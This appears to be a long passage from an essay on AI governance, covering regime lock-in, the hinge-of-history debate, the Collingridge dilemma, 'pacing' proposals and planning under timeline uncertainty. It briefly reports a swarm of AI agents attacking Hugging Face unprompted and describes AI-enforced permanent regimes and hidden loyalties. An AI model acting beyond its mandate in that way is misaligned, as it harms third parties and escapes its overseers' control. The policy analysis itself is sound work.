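The claim about form has the most evidence. France gets about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear reactors, while Germany closed its last ones in 2023, though the physics is the same in both countries. Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that societies can speed up some technologies relative to others, which he calls differential technology development. AI developers, for example, can choose to build tools that assist workers or agents that replace them. Anthony Aguirre's *The choice before us* (2025) proposes hard global limits that would keep general-purpose AI at about human level while leaving a large industry free to build specialised tools. Aguirre admits that this would take international cooperation, though he thinks it would take less than people assume.

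Mechanize's founders would reply that employers will choose agents that replace workers because those agents are worth more to them. That is a serious objection where companies compete freely, but the law often stops companies from using the most profitable form of a technology. For example, airlines could save money by flying with one pilot, but regulators don't let them.

Accepting determinism doesn't mean welcoming its results either. *Water Above the Ocean* is by another determinist, who worries about AI precisely because he thinks technology shapes politics so strongly. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he fears what will happen to citizens when governments no longer need their labour.

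### How early choices could last

The form AI takes at first matters more if it is hard to change later. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines a feature of society as locked in at a given time if its long-run state was quite uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards. By this definition, a locked-in society can keep changing, but only within narrow limits.

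Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, retells their main mechanism. A dominant government that wanted to make a constitution permanent could:

1. train an AI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal;
2. put that AI in charge of the courts, the police and the army, or build the constitution into every military and police robot;
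3. store copies of the AI in many places, so that no accident or attack destroys them all;
4. reload the original from time to time to check that later versions still have the same goal.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever Americans disagree about what their constitution means.

People have tried to make regimes permanent, but so far something has always stopped them. MacAskill thinks AI could help remove most of the usual causes of change.

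| What has ended regimes and their values | What could prevent it |
|---|---|
| Leaders die | Digital minds that don't age, or much longer human lives |
| The next generation disagrees | AI, and perhaps people, designed to share the old values |
| Citizens or soldiers rebel | Automated surveillance and enforcement |
| Foreign rivals win | One dominant power, or technology that strongly favours defence |
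| New inventions upset the balance | A point at which few major inventions remain |

A regime would not need all of this at once. MacAskill describes leaders who secure their power for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether the regime lasts permanently depends on whether its risk of losing power keeps falling. If it has a 10% chance of collapse in each period, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or more than 10,000 years, but it will eventually fall. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, the chance that it ever falls is only about 19%.

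All of this requires technology that nobody has. Today's methods can't reliably give an AI a goal, let alone one it would keep through centuries of new situations that its constitution doesn't cover. The mechanism could also do good if two countries used AI to enforce a treaty between them. That would solve the game at the start of this section, but the countries would first have to build the sort of AI that the treaty was meant to restrain.

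MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future will be. That would leave most of the variance in 2100, but a third is still a very large share to settle in one century if civilisation lasts for millions of years.

### Whether every age thinks itself pivotal

In the third century BC, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his king to conquer the neighbouring states at once because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, uses the story to illustrate how easily people overrate the importance of their own time. (Li Si is a mixed example. The dynasty he served collapsed within 15 years of unifying China, but later dynasties took up the idea of a single empire, and it lasted two thousand years.)

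MacAskill defines how influential a time is by how much good someone could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly at that time. He then asks how likely it is that people alive today are among the million most influential who will ever live. If humanity settles the galaxy and a trillion trillion people are still to come, a random person has a chance of

10^6 / 10^24 = 10^−18,

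or one in a million trillion. Even with only a hundred trillion people to come, the chance is one in a hundred million. Getting from there to a 10% chance takes evidence about ten million times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. For comparison, MacAskill puts the strength of a typical statistically significant clinical trial at about 3. He concludes that people who think they live at the hinge of history have probably made a mistake somewhere, much as someone who deals a pack of cards in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled it.

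Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that this calculation assumes the survival that is in question. People who think this is a pivotal time usually do so because humanity might *not* survive it. If *N* is the number of people to come, in millions, the right starting probability is the average of 1/*N* over all the possibilities, and small values of *N* dominate that average. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people of the present generation are the last. The starting probability is then at least

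0.1 × 1/7,700 ≈ 1 in 77,000,

which is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion. Reaching 10% now takes evidence with a strength of about 8,600. That is still a lot to ask of informal arguments about AI, but it is no longer absurd.

One answer to Mogensen is that anyone who cares mainly about the distant future should reason as if that future will be large, since otherwise there is little to influence. But this answer leaves out the possibility that what people do now decides whether that future will be large.

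MacAskill's second argument is that, historically, people have become more influential over time because they know more. A well-meaning European in 1600 had mistaken science and, by our standards, terrible moral views, and would have done better to save money for later generations. At 5% interest, a sum grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. So perhaps we should save as well and let wiser descendants decide how to use the money. Mogensen replies that the line between spending and investing is unclear here, because anything done for the sake of the far future is a kind of investment. He also points out that the argument implies that our own time is the most influential so far, which is the sort of claim MacAskill's first argument gives us reason to distrust.

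MacAskill was writing about philanthropists with money to invest. A legislature can't save its influence over AI companies for two centuries. It has to choose between acting now and acting in a few years, and whether a distant century will matter more doesn't affect that choice. His warning about bias still applies, particularly to researchers and donors whose careers depend on this decade being decisive.

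### Effects that fade or surprise

Actions may also fail to matter in the long run because later events erase their effects. History has been so turbulent that almost nothing anyone did in the year 1000 predictably improves life today. MacAskill answers that past turbulence doesn't guarantee future turbulence. A roulette ball, for example, bounces unpredictably and then settles in one slot. This is a good reply if AI removes the causes of change in the table above. Even if it doesn't, many actions are still worthwhile. For example, a law that prevents a disaster in 2030 is worth passing even if nobody can trace its effects in 2130.

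Unforeseeable consequences are a harder problem, and the history of AI already includes an example. When OpenAI announced its founding in 2015, it warned of how much damage human-level AI could do if people built or used it incorrectly. It later released ChatGPT and became a leader in the AI race. The AI Now Institute argues that the people most vocal about existential risk have sped up the industry as much as anyone. Nobody can know how AI would have developed without them, but some attempts to make AI safer may well have brought the danger closer.

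Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, criticise the false precision of calculations that multiply a small probability of catastrophe by an almost endless number of future people. The result outweighs every present concern, even though the probability is a guess. This criticism is fair, but it applies less to policies whose benefits would appear within a decade, such as audits for hidden loyalties in military AI, because we can judge those without counting future people. Governments also face uncertainty if they do nothing, because the results of leaving AI companies alone are no easier to foresee.

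### The Collingridge dilemma

*The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) describes a dilemma in regulating inventions. While a technology is new, a government could easily change it but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, change is slow and expensive because companies have invested in the technology, customers have adjusted to it and other systems depend on it.

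He drew his examples largely from cars, pollution and nuclear power. *Social Control of Technological Risks* tests the idea against four decades of later experience and finds that the trap is real but often escapable. Regulators usually lag and then catch up. Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road first and cleaned them up afterwards. The article finds that control has worked better for some kinds of risk than for others:

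| Control has been easier when | Control has been harder when |
|---|---|
| The technology is new but causes harm in a familiar way | The technology causes harm in a new way |
| Operators can build caution into equipment and routines, as in aviation | The harm depends on how people and politics react |
| The danger comes from the research itself | The technology is diffuse, wide-ranging and poorly defined |

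AI belongs in both columns. A few organisations train frontier models at a small number of sites, so regulators could supervise them somewhat as they supervise airlines and reactors. The danger from automated AI research would also arise while the research is under way. But once millions of people use AI for persuasion, hiring and surveillance, the right-hand column describes it well. The dilemma gives governments a reason to concentrate on training and research while only a few organisations do them.

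Letting regulation catch up later also works only if the damage is reversible. The article makes this point about nature, which must be able to recover once regulators act. Dirty air clears in time, but a locked-in constitution might be permanent, so the good record with cars and aircraft is little reassurance about that risk.

One way out of the dilemma is to learn sooner. *Artificial Canaries* proposes looking for early warning signs of transformative uses of AI that are near enough for governments to shape but haven't yet had their main effects. METR's measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research are an example. Such signs are useful only while somebody can still act on them. Intervention was still possible in June 2026, when a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two frontier models for everyone within five hours. It will be harder when hospitals and armies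 can't function without the models.

Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge's other remedies get less attention than the dilemma itself. He advised decision-makers to keep several technical options open, prefer choices they could easily correct, and stop any one technology from becoming too entrenched. A ministry following this advice might buy AI from three suppliers and keep enough trained officials to do the work by hand. It could then drop a system that turned out to be biased or to work against the ministry. If it had dismissed those officials, it would need years to train replacements.

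## How much time slowing measures would buy

Governments and companies could keep their options open for longer if AI changed more slowly. In 2026, people in the AI industry began to call for "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier AI capabilities without stopping it. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies asked the American government in a letter to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues recount in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to headlines in the newsletter The AI Daily Brief.

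Dario Amodei joined the call in September, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

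Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own. It has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to work such as alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend). Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic wants its competitors to slow down too.

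### What the model predicts

To estimate how long a rule would delay AI, forecasters run the AI Futures model with and without the rule and compare the dates on which AI reaches each milestone. Because the inputs are uncertain, the model produces a wide range of delays, and the forecasters report the median. Lifland (2026) estimated the delays to the full automation of AI research and to Top-Expert-Dominating AI in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

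| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delays are modest because research doesn't stop during the wait. The company carries on with the best model it has already cleared, which is only slightly behind the new one. Suppose researchers would work *k* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In a wait of *L* days, they do as much research as the new model would have let them do in *L*/*k* days, so each wait costs

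*L* (1 − 1/*k*) days.

| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old | Time lost in a 14-day wait | Time lost in a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 days | 5.5 days |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 days | 20 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days |
| 4 times | 10.5 days | 45 days |

At 1.5 times, a 60-day wait for each of six generations of models would cause a total delay of 120 days, which happens to be close to Gould and Bostock's figure. Their model is far more detailed, but the formula shows why a wait matters more during a fast takeoff. Each model is then much better than the last, so having to work with the old one slows progress considerably.

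Anthropic's six-week training delay gains much less time. Lifland's modelling suggests it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime, so a run that starts in January can use better algorithms than one that started in November. The delay also happens only once, while a waiting period applies to every new frontier model.

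### How far the numbers depend on the model

The two sets of estimates roughly agree, but this is weak evidence that they are right because both come from the same model. In August, even the model's most aggressive inputs produced less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the one METR reported in November. Lifland also assumed, generously, that the 60- to 90-day rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could try to avoid it by making many small improvements, each below the threshold.

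The results depend most on how much AI contributes to AI research. Tadepalli estimates that AI's direct share of Anthropic's acceleration is below half, compared with METR's figure of 80%. If he is right, researchers lose less by working with an older model, so a waiting period gains less time than the table shows. He concludes that his estimate favours rules that restrict computing power for research.

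### Checking that a company waits

A waiting period also needs a precise starting point, because companies change a model continually during training. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests this procedure:

1. The company saves a version of the model and sends an auditor its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the model.
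2. The clock starts when the auditor receives the hash. Until the wait ends, the company may use that version only for safety testing, though it may continue training it.
3. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named version early to deal with a specific incident.

The wait could start at 10 days and rise to 90, since some problems, such as misbehaviour by large groups of agents, take longer to find.

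The hash proves which model the company registered, but not what the company did with it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could break almost any such rule on computers that nobody monitors. An auditor would therefore need a reliable account of all the company's computing power, even to enforce a rule that isn't about computing power.

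### A cap on computing power for research

The same accounts would make a stronger measure possible. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. That share is 64% in their example of a company without a cap. They roughly estimate that capping it at 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

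Their estimate is plausible. Going from 64% to 15% leaves a company with 23% of its former research computing power. By the formula Tadepalli uses, this would roughly halve the rate of software progress if research labour stayed the same (0.23^0.45 ≈ 0.52). Progress would slow further if the company also had to run fewer AI researchers. At half speed, a milestone that was one year away would take two years.

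But a 15% cap would allow research more computing power as the company's total grew. If that total grew 3.75-fold each year, the rate used earlier for the industry, research would have as much computing power after about 13 months as it had before the cap. Regulators would have to keep lowering the percentage to slow AI for longer.

Under the proposal, a company logs every job on its chips, sorts the jobs by whether they make AI more capable, publishes the totals, and lets an outside auditor check them. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest publishing the totals every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company says do not advance capabilities. They admit that a company determined to cheat could evade the basic version, for example by using outside computers or mislabelling research. They think extra measures could let auditors limit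 the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported using exactly the 15% cap could really be using 21%, which is 40% more than allowed.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) note that a compute cap slows research at once, while a rule against using recent models has more effect later. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two.

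### A slowdown to 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* goes much further. Its main scenario, Plan A, describes how governments could delay superintelligence until 2040. The United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and they then develop more capable AI slowly and together. Each side could also destroy the other's AI computing power, an arrangement called "mutually assured compute destruction" by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

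Public research is a safeguard and a means of verification, because it lets each government see what the others' companies are doing. Inspectors would also have to look for secret projects, which a system for auditing a few willing companies could not find. The plan therefore depends on cooperation between rival states, and it is offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

In November they said they expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, two years before the deal in the scenario. A cap that delayed this by one year, to 2028, would still leave it before the deal. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate during the pause. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing.

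| Measure | Estimated effect | What someone has to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities 2–3 days later | When the training run begins |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Top-Expert-Dominating AI 3.5–5 months later | Which models the company uses for research |
| 15% cap on research computing power | Intelligence explosion about a year later | How the company uses all its chips |
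| Plan A | Superintelligence in 2040 | AI research and chips in every major country |

### Losing ground to China

If only American companies waited, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months could use up the American lead over China, which is about four months. This danger is one of Amodei's reasons for opposing a pause.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the US lead of a few months matters less than computing power, and that the United States has about nine times as much of it as China. A leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack thinks this makes the American company's research about 1.9 times as fast. On that estimate, the American company could give up much of its research computing power and still keep up.

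This argument works better for a mild cap than for the one Larsen and Dean propose. If both companies start by using 64% of their computing power for research, the American one, which has 3.5 times as much in total, would match its rival's research computing at about 18% (64% / 3.5). At 15%, it would fall slightly behind a Chinese company with no cap. Parrack also considers scenarios in which China pools its computing power in one project or export controls on chips fail, either of which would shrink the American advantage.

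However, slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones somewhat. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that Chinese developers would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. Pacing would also give American companies time to improve their security. Parrack warns that without better security, a rival could take much of the lead overnight. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants Congress to combine pacing with three bills aimed at restraining China.

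Given these replies, a delay of a few months seems acceptable. The replies don't hold for a delay of many years, which is why Lifland thinks a delay that long would need an international agreement.

### What delay costs

Slowing AI also delays its benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI could speed up medicine, some patients would die because of a four-month delay, but the delay could still save lives overall if it prevented a disaster that would have killed more people or set medicine back.

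wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears that even a temporary pause could end progress for a very long time. In this view, AI advances quickly because investors keep putting in more money. If a pause broke that momentum, they might not come back, and never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. The argument about investors is a reasonable objection to a full pause, but a much weaker one to a waiting period, since companies could go on selling their products. Under Larsen and Dean's example of reallocation, the share of computing power that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. Customers would get more use out of existing AI while they waited longer for better AI.

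It may also be possible to reduce the danger without delaying anything. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and work on capabilities. In the model, shifting computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. The best rule Gan tested, which also cut capability research, lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

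Gan's result supports giving customers less computing power, while Larsen and Dean propose giving them more. But the result assumes that adding computing power improves safety at a predictable rate. If researchers mainly need time to understand each new model, or governments need time to act, taking computing power from customers would not replace a slowdown.

### Who would set the pace

Amodei wrote in September that when Anthropic argues for regulation, critics accuse it of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules for its own benefit. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's November proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

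Anthropic has an interest in the rules. A law that slowed every company equally would tend to preserve the leader's advantage, and testing requirements cost less for a company that already does the tests. Yet Amodei wants to keep companies liable for harm they carelessly cause and to let states pass stricter laws, neither of which helps Anthropic avoid regulation. Congress could reduce the danger of regulatory capture by having someone other than the companies write the tests and set the length of the wait.

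Dave Karpf worries more about companies policing themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he says he believes that Amodei is sincere but notes that Amodei is not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Karpf is particularly sceptical of evaluators who work inside AI companies. He argues that bank supervisors have influence because the government requires banks to admit them, and that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desks will eventually apply for a job at the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's role at Enron, where the accounting firm failed to act as an independent check.

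Amodei partly answers this in his November essay by calling for a law requiring all frontier companies to admit evaluators. But legal access doesn't settle who pays the evaluators, and Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence show how much control a company can keep over what the public learns. A regulator could pay evaluators from a levy on the companies and decide for itself what to publish.

### Too little to matter

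In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers Anthropic's 14-day wait for each generation of models almost too short to discuss. If AI that nobody can stop is six generations away, and all progress halts during each wait, the company gains 6 × 14 = 84 days. He thinks Anthropic should stop building such AI, whatever its competitors do.

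His arithmetic favors Anthropic too much, since progress continues during the wait. Gould and Bostock estimate that superintelligence would be delayed by 37 days, less than half his figure. They also point out that the delay from the 60-day wait would fall far short of the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped for in September. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days. It would probably require more, because each day of waiting adds about 2.6 days of delay in the 14-day case but only 2.1 in the 60-day case. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had already suggested in August that companies use only AI at least nine months old for AI research.

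The best argument for the 14-day wait is that it serves as practice, letting a company find out whether its staff comply, how to define a new model and what testers can discover in two weeks. Lifland welcomes it partly for this reason. But the experiment will be worth little if no law or agreement follows, because Anthropic has not committed to the longer wait if its competitors don't adopt it too.

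### What the time would be for

Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers would have learned little about dangerous AI by studying them in the extra time. He now thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal, and that one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. This is also a reason to prefer measures that work late in a takeoff, when researchers would have the most relevant models to study.

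Lifland disagrees about how much time is enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, because nobody is within a year or two of confidently knowing how to align superintelligent AI. Larsen and Dean would therefore use a year's delay mainly to negotiate a longer one.

Legislating also takes more time than a waiting period would provide. California's disclosure law took 12 months, so a four-month delay would cover only a third of that time. A one-year delay would be enough only if legislators had a bill ready at the start.

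Companies could also use a waiting period to learn from the public. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes that a company be allowed to use a model to build its successor only after the public has been able to use it for 90 days. Outsiders could then find faults that the company's own testers had missed, and the company could no longer keep its best AI to itself while using it to build something better. But a model that can find weaknesses in software might do harm as soon as the public has it. The company would need to finish safety tests on such a model before the 90 days began, which would delay the successor further.

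## Choosing what to do now when the date is uncertain

Forecasts of when AI will transform society differ by decades, and the measures AI companies have adopted so far to slow AI development would delay that date by days or weeks. Anyone choosing a policy, a project or a career this year therefore has to do so without knowing when the transformation will come. The date is still one factor in the choice, along with what each option could achieve and how long it would take to have an effect.

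### A quick project and a slow one

Suppose a charity can afford only one of two projects. The quick one is worth 1 if transformation comes after 2029, and the slow one is worth 3 if it comes after 2037. Either project is worth nothing if transformation comes sooner. Each project's expected value is its worth multiplied by the chance that it pays off in time.

The table does this for two invented forecasts and three real ones. Two of the real ones come from Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord gives his own forecast and discusses Kokotajlo's.

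| Forecast | Chance of transformation after 2029 | Chance after 2037 | Quick project | Slow project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, later dates | 80% | 50% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Invented, earlier dates | 70% | 20% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Ord, March 2026 | About 85% | About 50% | 0.85 | 1.5 |
| Alexander, 2026 (for AGI) | About 68% | About 43% | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | 72% | 24% | 0.72 | 0.72 |

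The rows for real forecasters are rough, because the forecasters define the event differently and published figures for only a few dates. Kokotajlo's are for January 2029 and January 2037, when presidential terms end. Even so, it is surprising that Kokotajlo, one of the best-known believers in short timelines, should have been indifferent between the two projects in March. His dates have since moved earlier, which favours the quick project.

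The slow project is the better choice whenever a world that gets through 2029 untransformed has more than a one-in-three chance of also getting through 2037. Planning around a median date makes this easy to miss. Alexander's median for AGI is 2034, so someone who treated that year as a deadline would reject the slow project, even though it is worth nearly twice as much as the alternative under Alexander's forecast.

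Ord once made a similar mistake. After publishing *The Precipice*, he thought it was too late to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have influence. But he gives transformative AI only a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a new book would keep 80% of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still their best option about half the time once they account for AI.

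Uncertainty about the date is not a reason to wait for better evidence. Wiblin reports that in August Ord's median estimate for transformative AI was still 2038, but Ord could not rule out its arrival within nine months. Ord compares an official who picks the most convenient date to a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year.

### Whether a near date deserves extra weight

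The example assumes that the quick project, if it succeeds, does the same amount of good whatever the date of transformation. Many people who work on AI risk think that action does more good if the date is near, because few others will have prepared. Suppose the quick project is worth *m* instead of 1 if transformation comes between 2030 and 2037. On the first invented forecast, its expected value becomes 0.3*m* + 0.5, which exceeds the slow project's 1.5 only if *m* is above 3.3. On Kokotajlo's March forecast, any *m* above 1 is enough.

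Delaney's *What timelines to act on* gives two more reasons to favour near dates. We can better predict how AI will be built if it comes soon, and a person who plans for an early date can switch to a longer plan later, while switching from a longer plan to a shorter one may happen too late. There are also reasons to plan for later dates. Some work, such as building a movement or negotiating certain treaties, has to happen in sequence, and nobody can rush it at the end. Many people in the field are also young and will have more influence in ten years.

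In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor add that resources can grow. They estimate that the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has historically grown 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by 2.1 to 6. Each person would then contribute a smaller share, but the larger effort could do things that are impossible by 2027.

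Their answer depends on whether someone is offering labour or money. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may do most good by preparing for an early date. Donors may do more good by planning for the mid-2030s, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well when there is no time to train people. These are judgements from what they call a rough research note, but the distinction between labour and money is sensible.

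AI might also weaken the objection that little can be finished in time. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* suggests starting long research projects now so that AI agents can complete them within a few years. But the leaders of AI companies, or the agents they defer to, would have to choose those projects, so researchers would first need to make their ideas credible inside the companies.

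Delaney leans towards near dates and suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile of one's forecast, which for Alexander's AGI forecast is about 2029. This rule is handy for one person, but like the median, it replaces a wide range with a single year. A government or a large foundation can avoid this problem by funding projects for several dates. Ord suspects that the world at large prepares too little for an early date, while specialists in AI risk may already be betting on one.

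### What each view recommends

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform society, so they favour resilience, research that reduces uncertainty, and wider adoption. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that drastic measures meant to control a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology. AI would then cause the kinds of harm that earlier technologies did, such as inequality, and restricting it to a few licensed companies could easily add to them.

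Kokotajlo and his colleagues favour slowing AI down, protecting it from theft and reaching an agreement with China. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, superintelligence arrives in 2040, but it would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint regulatory regime with China the linchpin, because analysts in the scenario keep warning that China would carry on if America slowed down alone.

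The two camps can agree on some policies and not others because the chance of early transformation needed to justify a policy depends on its cost and the loss it would prevent. If a measure costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* if transformation comes early, it is worth adopting when the chance of an early date exceeds *C*/*L*. For a loss of 50, a measure that costs 1 is worth adopting if the chance is above 2%, and one that costs 20 is worth adopting if it is above 40%. People who put the chance at 10% and people who put it at 60% should both support the measure that costs 1, but only the latter group should support the one that costs 20.

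This reasoning is easy to abuse. Sarma and colleagues point out that anyone can defend almost any precaution by imagining a catastrophe large enough to make *C*/*L* tiny. The harm from excessive caution is also easier to overlook than a disaster, because nobody can count the inventions researchers never pursued. Some of the harm from a rule also depends on the date, since a temporary restriction on AI research does more damage if it lasts twenty years.

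### Measures that hold up across dates

In July 2025 CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, held a two-day workshop to find near-term predictions on which the two camps strongly disagreed. The participants were surprised to find none. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk that November, members of both camps listed what they agree on. The table gives some of the policies they listed, each with a reason that fits either forecast.

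| Measure | Use if transformation takes decades | Use if it takes years |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on safety incidents | Regulators learn which harms are common | Governments get early signs of losing control |
| Independent audits during and after training | Buyers can judge whether a product is reliable | Outsiders learn of dangerous abilities before release |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Staff can expose ordinary misconduct | Staff can expose a secret intelligence explosion |
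| Technical experts in government | Ministries buy and use AI more sensibly | Somebody can assess a new model within days |
| Wider use of AI | The economy benefits sooner | Defenders can find and fix weaknesses in software |

Both camps also want to keep present AI systems from controlling critical infrastructure, weapons or government decisions on their own. They also predicted that the world of early 2029 would look basically like that of 2025, with AI still unable to make scientific discoveries independently, but ten months later an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The policies still make sense because they never depended on that prediction.

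People can agree on a measure and still disagree about the terms on which a legislature should adopt it. In June 2026, Axios described a 269-page draft of a federal law that would require large AI developers to report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers and give the government's AI testing centre $100 million a year. For three years, it would also override state laws on the development of AI models. A supporter of incident reporting would have to decide whether gaining it justified overriding those state laws.

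Governments can also agree today on rules that take effect only if a specified event occurs. Sarma and colleagues match each kind of policy to the evidence it should follow. Security rules should respond to what a model can do, even before its release. Help for workers can respond to lost jobs and falling wages. Support for research shouldn't start and stop with each new forecast.

American unemployment insurance already works this way, since states extend benefits automatically when unemployment passes a set level. But that trigger doesn't count people who stop looking for work, as the economists in Karger's study expect millions to do if AI progress is rapid. A better trigger would also use the share of adults who have jobs. Governments would still have to build the system beforehand, because expanding benefits and retraining takes years of legislation and administration.

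Capability triggers are harder to write. Sarma and colleagues say that forecasters who expect a late date should reconsider once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. If two working weeks count as 80 hours, METR's 27-hour horizon would reach that after 1.6 doublings, or around May 2027 at the current pace. But people will dispute whether test tasks count as projects and whether a 50% success rate is enough. AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones without much change in policy, so Sarma and colleagues advise against automatic triggers. A legislature could compromise by naming an official who must publish a response within a fixed time after a model crosses the threshold.

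Even robust measures can come too late. A new team of government experts might need three years to become useful, and it wouldn't have that long if the AI Futures Project's dates are right.

### What individuals and small groups can do

Most evidence about individual influence is anecdotal, and much of it comes from people describing their own success. But it suggests that the right choice varies even among people who share a forecast. Delaney thinks employees of frontier AI companies should concentrate on very early dates and high-school students on later ones.

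When Ord first met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance", and Ord didn't know what he meant by it. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and several governments seek their advice. Such a field would probably have emerged eventually, but governments could hardly have consulted specialists in 2026 if nobody had started training them years earlier.

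Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 have joined. Ord believes founding it has achieved thousands of times as much as his own donations would have. Some members would have given anyway, so the true multiple is lower. The growth also took 17 years, which is too long for a donor worried that AI could transform society by 2028.

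One vote rarely decides an outcome. In Monterey Park, for example, the ban on data centres passed by almost 9,000 votes. The people who got the question onto the ballot had far more influence than any single voter, because without them there would have been nothing to vote on. So far, local organising has had much more effect on where companies build data centres than on what their models do.

**Whistleblowing.** When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI reversed the policy within days of the news site Vox reporting on it, and released most former employees from their agreements, which left them free to speak. This is an unusually clear case of exposure changing a company's policy. But few employees can afford such a risk, which is why legal protection matters.

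### How far anyone can trace influence

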